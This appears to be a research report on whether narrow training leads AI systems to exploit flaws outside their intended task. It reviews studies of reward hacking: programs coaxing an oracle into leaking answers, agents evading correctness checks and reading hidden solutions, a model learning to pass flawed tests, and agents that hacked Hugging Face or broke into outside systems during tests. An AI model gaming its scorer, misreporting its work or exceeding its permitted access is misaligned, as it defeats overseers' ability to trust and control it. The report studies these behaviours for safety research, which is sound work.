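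The second premise holds only in a weaker form. A representation of the world still takes a great deal of data and capacity, but gains on the narrow task don't have to justify them, because the developers have already supplied both for other reasons. This removes the main support for the third premise. Training only has to put existing knowledge to use, which could be worthwhile even for a small gain in score. A defender can still answer that general knowledge is not knowledge of a particular coupling, and that training on a narrow task does little to connect the two.

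### Informed search

In *informed search*, a system that already has knowledge of the world generates the variants. Selection among them can still be blind.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves programs much as a genetic algorithm does, but a language model proposes the changes. The model suggests valid code that builds on the parent programs and any advice from the user, rather than flipping symbols at random. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The researchers write that this kind of search can often succeed with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than ordinary local search, although each candidate takes far more computing to produce. In one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve's constructions improved greatly once the researchers told it how good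 a construction was possible.

Reinforcement learning can also start from a language model. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common method gives each answer a weight

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one answer in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing, A is about 3.9 for the successful one. If half of them succeed, A is 1 for each success. A lone success therefore gets almost four times the weight, whether it is a brilliant solution or a trick.

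Training can reinforce only what the model writes. Suppose pretraining leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that an answer contains a certain trick, and each training step uses 1,600 answers. About 80% of steps will then include at least one example. If the chance is one in a trillion, the trick will almost never appear in training. Pretraining can determine which of these cases applies even if it included no information about this scorer.

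### Shortcuts in English

Georgiev and colleagues sometimes saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Their fullest example is a game in which its programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs earned 1,000 points for a correct guess, but lost 1 point for each value of the function they looked up and 10 for each question they asked an "oracle". The oracle was a cheap language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it completely.

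At first, the programs sent the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. But some ways of asking led the oracle to mention the function in its reply, and eventually the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they got it to do so. The researchers therefore limited the oracle's replies to "yes" and "no".

Selection alone could have favored this coupling, since a harmless question may draw out the function by accident, and the program that produced it will then score better. But the search had to produce questions first. There are about 10^57 strings of 40 letters and spaces, so a search that changed characters at random would hardly ever produce a readable sentence. AlphaEvolve could write a sentence in one step because a language model proposed its changes. The number of lucky steps needed to link two domains therefore depends on what generates the proposals.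 For example, a language model in place of the chip-layout program would start with much of the knowledge needed to write the message to an engineer.

A second game shows informed search, because AlphaEvolve's language model had an explicit model of the coupling and used it to choose what to try next. The programs had to find a $110 prize by questioning three guards, some of whom might lie, and cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy, but it averaged only $83 because the guards often misunderstood its convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve identified this problem in its written reasoning and tried simpler, more explicit wordings, which raised the average to $93 and then $94. The guards' reading ability was not part of the logic puzzle, so this was boundary-crossing, though harmless.

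In other cases, it is less clear what the search represented. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer uses language models to evolve faster programs for graphics chips. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let its programs avoid the correctness check. A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), measured how much such flaws can inflate results. On a standard set of 200 tasks, the evolved programs ran 3.13 times as fast as the originals on average, but only 1.49 times as fast when the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some programs had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

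Dharna and colleagues describe a case that looks like deception but may not have required any model of the deceived party. In a system called ACES, one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. An archive collects puzzles with as many combinations of skills as possible. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments listing skills that the code didn't need, and the second model included those skills in its labels. Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but the first model's instructions named the skills to aim for, so it is unsurprising that it listed them in comments. The archive then kept the puzzles whose comments had been reflected in the labels. The problem stopped when the researchers showed the second model only the code.

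In at least some settings, code agents often raise their scores on tests they can see without improving on hidden tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found this in 73.8% of attempts to speed up graphics-chip programs and 46.8% of attempts to improve other algorithms. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. These figures include ordinary overfitting to the visible tests, so they don't measure how often the agents used a coupling outside the task.

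### A coding task with three planted flaws

Evolutionary search of this kind leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but reinforcement learning changes them, so researchers can ask whether narrow training builds a representation of the scorer. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked this from the start of training.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests an answer passed, but the tests were incomplete and the software that ran them had three planted flaws. The researchers used a second, complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether answers worked. The model saw only the problem statements, which mentioned neither the hidden tests nor the flaws. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on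 the training tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests, it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while hacks grew to about 65% of answers.

At intervals, the researchers showed the model the same fixed set of problems and answers and asked three questions about each. Did the answer solve the problem? Would a limited evaluator accept it? Was there a specific way for it to pass while failing the task? Two other language models marked the replies from 0 to 5, and human checkers agreed with 92% of the marks they audited. The three abilities crossed the researchers' threshold in order:

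- assessing whether an answer is correct, at step 27
- predicting what the evaluator will accept, at step 47
- explaining how an answer could exploit the evaluator, at step 103

Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began at step 164. They also found that signals of the three abilities appeared in the model's internal activity four to seven steps before the corresponding replies.

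The replies helped predict what the model would do later. Among checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that hacked in fewer than 5% of answers, those with low marks had a hacking rate of about 5% twenty steps later, compared with 37% for those with high marks.

This is strong evidence against the third premise for language models. Before the hacking developed, the model could fully explain about 15% of the sample hacks, with high marks on all three questions. Late in training, it could do so for about 77%. Training on a narrow task with a single score had strengthened the model's representation of its evaluator, because that representation helped raise the score.

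The questions may overstate what the model represents while it works, because they supply part of the idea by mentioning a limited evaluator and asking what it might miss. But the questions stayed the same throughout, so the rise must reflect a change in the model.

Model size made a large difference. Under the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 10% on the combined measure and hacked in 8% of its answers, while one with 7 billion scored 62% and hacked in 48%. This gives some support to the second premise, since the smallest model developed neither the representation nor the behavior. But that model may also have been too weak at programming to carry out the hacks.

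### The hack at step 40

Beigi and colleagues print a series of answers from different points in training, and the series doesn't fit a simple account in which the model first understands the evaluator and then exploits it. At step 20, the model solves a sorting problem honestly. At step 40, it submits a hack, and its written reasoning treats the hack as a correct solution. At step 80, the reasoning expresses doubt, and at step 140, it acknowledges that the answer doesn't solve the problem but predicts that the tests will accept it.

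The first hack in this series thus came before the model passed the threshold for predicting the evaluator, and more than 60 steps before it passed the threshold for explaining exploits. It came after step 27, when the model had supposedly begun to assess correctness, but the marking scheme rewards clear and specific judgments even if they are wrong. At step 27 the model began to give verdicts readily, but it learned to distinguish a hack from a solution much later. At step 40 it judged 82% of the sample hacks to be correct solutions and 11% to be incorrect. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%.

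This suggests that the model first exploits a flaw in the tests by chance, then comes to represent the gap between the tests and the task, and finally exploits that gap reliably. An answer occasionally happens to exploit a flaw, and its high score makes similar answers more common. As they accumulate, training strengthens whatever helps the model produce them deliberately. On this reading, the model needs to represent the gap to exploit it often, but not to exploit it the first time.

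Some other results fit this sequence. Beigi and colleagues grouped checkpoints from before step 164 by their hack rate and their combined mark. One group had low marks but already hacked in 15% to 30% of answers, so a fair amount of hacking is possible without much of the representation. Twenty steps later, this group's hack rate was 25%, compared with 63% for the group that had started with similar hack rates but high marks. The representation seems to matter more for the growth of hacking than for its beginning.

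Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, saw a similar order over a much shorter period. They had three language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and access to a file system where the solution was hidden. The models often played several games before first reading the solution, but after that they almost always did it again. Their weights never changed, so remembering the success must have been enough to make the behavior reliable. Selection could explain part of the pattern, though, because a run that contains one hack is more likely to come from a model that was already prone to hacking.

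"Chance" may be the wrong word for the find at step 40. The model's reasoning already included a correct account of how its answer would affect the comparison with the expected result, which took knowledge of the programming language from pretraining. The search was therefore not entirely blind, although the reasoning lacked the recognition that this didn't count as solving the problem. The printed series is a single example, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer.

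### Closing the flaws and removing the directions

Beigi and colleagues then took the model at step 180, when it was hacking in about 40% of answers, and continued training separate copies under different rewards. They gave the copies no information about the change in scoring.

In three of the copies, two of the three flaws were repaired. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of answers exploited the remaining flaw, and these made up 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model became better at explaining that flaw 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit it more. A model that has already learned to exploit one flaw may therefore start on another by representing it first, rather than by finding it by chance.

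Another copy received rewards from the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but its replies to the three questions hardly changed. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Some of that speed may come from writing habits that remained after training on the complete tests, not only from knowledge of the evaluator.

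Drexler expected cost-sensitive optimization to exclude capabilities that a task doesn't need. Honest rewards did not remove this capability, at least in 80 steps, but the training did not penalize the model for keeping it. Random rewards reduced it from 74% to about 15% in 70 steps. Removing the incentive for a behavior can therefore leave the knowledge behind it intact, which matters for every remedy that changes the score, including judging steps instead of outcomes.

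To test whether the representation affected behavior, the researchers compared the model's internal activity when its replies received high and low marks. The average difference gave a direction for each of the three abilities. Subtracting the activity along all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. The model's coding accuracy in a setting without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59.

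In this report's terms, the result is evidence of more than an implicit model, because the language model's behavior depended on the information. But the intervention didn't eliminate hacking. It also reduced answers that passed the flawed tests but only partly passed the complete ones, and it increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions are generally involved in fitting answers to an evaluator. Some of the remaining hacks may come from habits that don't use the representation, or the three directions may capture only part of it.

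During training, the model's behavior also changed outside programming. Checkpoints with higher combined marks gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the marks rose about 45 training steps before those answers became common. This is a correlation within one kind of training, but it would be surprising if training on a narrow task affected only what a model knew about that task.

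### Two models with the same pretraining

If pretraining supplies the knowledge, it might be enough to produce the crossings by itself. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models on jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution, but the workspace also contained shortcuts, such as files with precomputed answers. Thaman describes such shortcuts as typical of how people test AI agents.

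Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and pretraining. Their developers then tuned V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. Both models started with the same knowledge of files, tests and checking scripts, so the knowledge alone did not lead to many shortcuts. The benchmark is newer than either model, so R1-Zero must have carried the tendency over from other tasks.

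Thaman warns that this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining, and V3's example answers may have taught it to avoid shortcuts. Within each of the other three companies in the study, models that relied more on reinforcement learning also had higher rates, but those models differ in even more ways. The sample is also small, and V3's rates for single families, between 0.4% and 0.8%, are hard to reconcile with the stated ten instances per family. With six steps per instance, even one shortcut would give a rate of 1.7%, though an error of that size could not account for the overall gap.

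When models showed their reasoning, they gave an explicit reason for the shortcut in 72% of episodes, usually that it was more efficient. In those episodes, the model described how an action outside the intended task would lead to a good result before taking it. This is what explicitly modeling the link between domains would look like, provided that the written reasoning influenced the choice.

Thaman changed the workspace by restricting access to files, protecting the checking scripts and verifying intermediate steps. The average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs completed stayed at about 83%. The models' knowledge was unchanged, but they had fewer couplings to exploit.

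### When honest answers fail

Knowledge of the world can also make boundary-crossing less likely, by making the honest solution easier to find. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write programs for graphics chips. An early 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was meant to improve. When a model cannot write a correct program, tricks like this are probably the only answers that earn a reward, and the weighting described above then reinforces them heavily. The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, partly to avoid this. The larger model still found a subtler trick, which was to improve the easy parts of a program and leave the important ones unchanged.

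To hack, a model has to be capable enough to produce the hack and weak enough at the task for the hack to be worth more than honest work. These two thresholds can be far apart, so the hack rate could rise with capability and then fall. This could reconcile the finding above with that of Beigi and colleagues, whose smallest model hacked least.

Harder tasks increase hacking, whereas a better model reduces it. Thaman made each job harder without adding opportunities for shortcuts, and the hacking rate rose for all 13 models. It went from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Honest solutions to the harder jobs took a median of 23 actions, up from 12. Roth and colleagues also found more hacking in most of their games as difficulty increased. Instructions that forbade hacking reduced it but didn't stop it.

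A case from Dharna and colleagues suggests that the kind of prior knowledge matters as well as the amount. Researchers at OpenAI pretrained a model on videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. The model learned to trigger a fault that displayed an item without making it, which earned the reward but left the model without the tool it needed for later stages. A version with extra training on the opening minutes of the game didn't learn to do this. The researchers thought this was because it was better at making simple tools and so reached the larger rewards that real tools bring.

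Whether training exploits a coupling therefore depends on how much reward the honest alternative would get, as well as on what it takes to represent the coupling. Defenders of the third premise usually leave out the comparison with the honest alternative, though the premise depends on it.

### Agents that left their tests

Two reports describe crossings on a much larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet.

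The tasks were narrow. Anthropic's models had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target, and the company found no sign that they had pursued any goal beyond that. In the OpenAI case, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats. Narrow tasks therefore did not keep either company's models within the domain their testers had in mind. Drexler distinguishes between limiting a system's task and limiting its knowledge, and the testers had limited only the task.

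These incidents are weak evidence about other kinds of work. Unlike a chip-layout job, a cybersecurity test requires the skills used to break into systems, and Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards of its released products. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, though many of those came from work in which an attack would not have helped. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the models that they had no internet access. The internet connection was a coupling that the testers had mistakenly left out of their description, much as Layzell had left out the oscilloscope.
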